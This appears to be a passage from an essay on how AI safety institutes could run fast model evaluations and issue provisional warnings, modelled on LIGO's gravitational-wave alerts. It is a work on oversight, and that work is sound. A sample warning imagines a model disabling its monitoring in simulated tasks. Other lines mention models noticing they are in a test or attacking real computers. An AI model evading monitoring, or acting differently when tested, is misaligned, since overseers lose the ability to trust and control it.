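More staff would help with some questions but wouldn't shorten an eight-week trial. METR spent about 27 person-weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Six or seven people could do that much work in 30 days if they could divide it up neatly, but some steps have to wait for others.

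Preparation would help more. LIGO and Virgo spent some of the five months finishing reviews they had meant to complete before the detectors started. In 2017, with more practice, they took 60 days to announce a collision between two neutron stars. Institutes could write their tasks, train their graders and agree on a threshold before a model arrives.

In a 30-day review of one narrow claim, two institutes might spend the first three days on small trial runs to catch wrong file names and broken connections. They would test the model separately until day 14, then compare results and trace any differences by day 20. A review committee would have a week to ask questions and order repeats, and the last three days would be for writing up. This schedule is tight. The 2024 pilot took up to two months with much easier tests, although it was the institutes' first attempt.

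### A quick alert and a slow claim

LIGO announces a detection twice, to different standards. The first announcement is a quick alert that lets astronomers look for the source before it fades. It gives a rough position in the sky and an estimate of how often noise alone would produce such a signal. Astronomers know the alert may be withdrawn. The scientific claim comes months later, after the full review.

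Before 2019 the alerts went only to astronomers who had agreed to keep them confidential. Software spotted GW150914 within minutes, and these astronomers heard about it two days later. They could look for its source months before the detection committee reached a verdict.

Safety institutes could likewise warn early and reassure late, since a wrong reassurance usually costs more. The process might go like this:

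1. Testers who see something dangerous tell the lab the same day and save the transcripts, the settings and the exact version of the model. If the model is attacking real computers, the lab disconnects it before doing anything else.
2. Within two days, a second institute looks for ordinary explanations, such as a broken test or a grader's mistake. It also checks whether the model seemed to know that it was in a simulation, and repeats the important tasks with another grader.
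3. Within five days, the first institute publishes a warning marked "provisional". Details that would help an attacker go only to the people who can fix the problem.
4. Within 30 days, it confirms, changes or withdraws the warning, and explains why.
5. The institute says nothing reassuring until separate teams have finished their tests and a review committee has approved the result. If the lab releases the model before then, the institute states publicly that the review is unfinished.

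A provisional warning could be short: "This model disabled its monitoring in four of 1,000 simulated office tasks. A second institute has confirmed the four cases but has not yet tested the model on new tasks. We will report again on 14 March." Readers would learn what happened and how much checking remains.

The second institute's quick check shouldn't become a veto. If the second institute disagrees or is too busy to answer, the first should issue the warning anyway and disclose the disagreement or lack of response.

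### Would false alarms destroy trust?

Some warnings would be false. Suppose an institute tests 40 models a year, and four have a serious problem. Its quick tests find three of these, but also wrongly flag 5% of the other 36. It would issue about five warnings a year, and nearly two of them would be false, so people might well stop listening.

Now suppose the second institute's check removes four-fifths of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real ones. That leaves about three warnings a year, and only about one in eight is false. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a two-day check could achieve if the second institute doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

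LIGO's experience is fairly encouraging. In their 2019–2020 observing run, LIGO and Virgo sent out 80 public alerts and withdrew 24. Astronomers kept using the alerts because they knew roughly how reliable each one was and were told when one was wrong. But a false alert wastes part of an astronomer's night at the telescope, whereas a false warning about an AI model could drive away a lab's customers and frighten people who have no way to judge it. Institutes should therefore publish running counts of confirmed and withdrawn warnings, and give withdrawals as much publicity as warnings.

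Officials could also overreact. A provisional warning is a good reason to delay a release for a few weeks or limit who can use a model, but a permanent ban should wait for the full review.

Silence can also damage trust. If an institute knew about a danger for five months and told nobody, people would have good reason to doubt its next reassurance.

The labs' reaction may be a bigger problem than the public's. Where access is voluntary, a lab that dislikes a warning can refuse to submit its next model, and an institute that expects this may keep quiet. Nondisclosure terms like those in the American order could stop the institute from speaking at all. The right to issue a provisional warning therefore has to be in the agreement before testing starts. If a lab won't accept that, the institute should at least make the refusal public, so nobody mistakes the institute's silence for approval.
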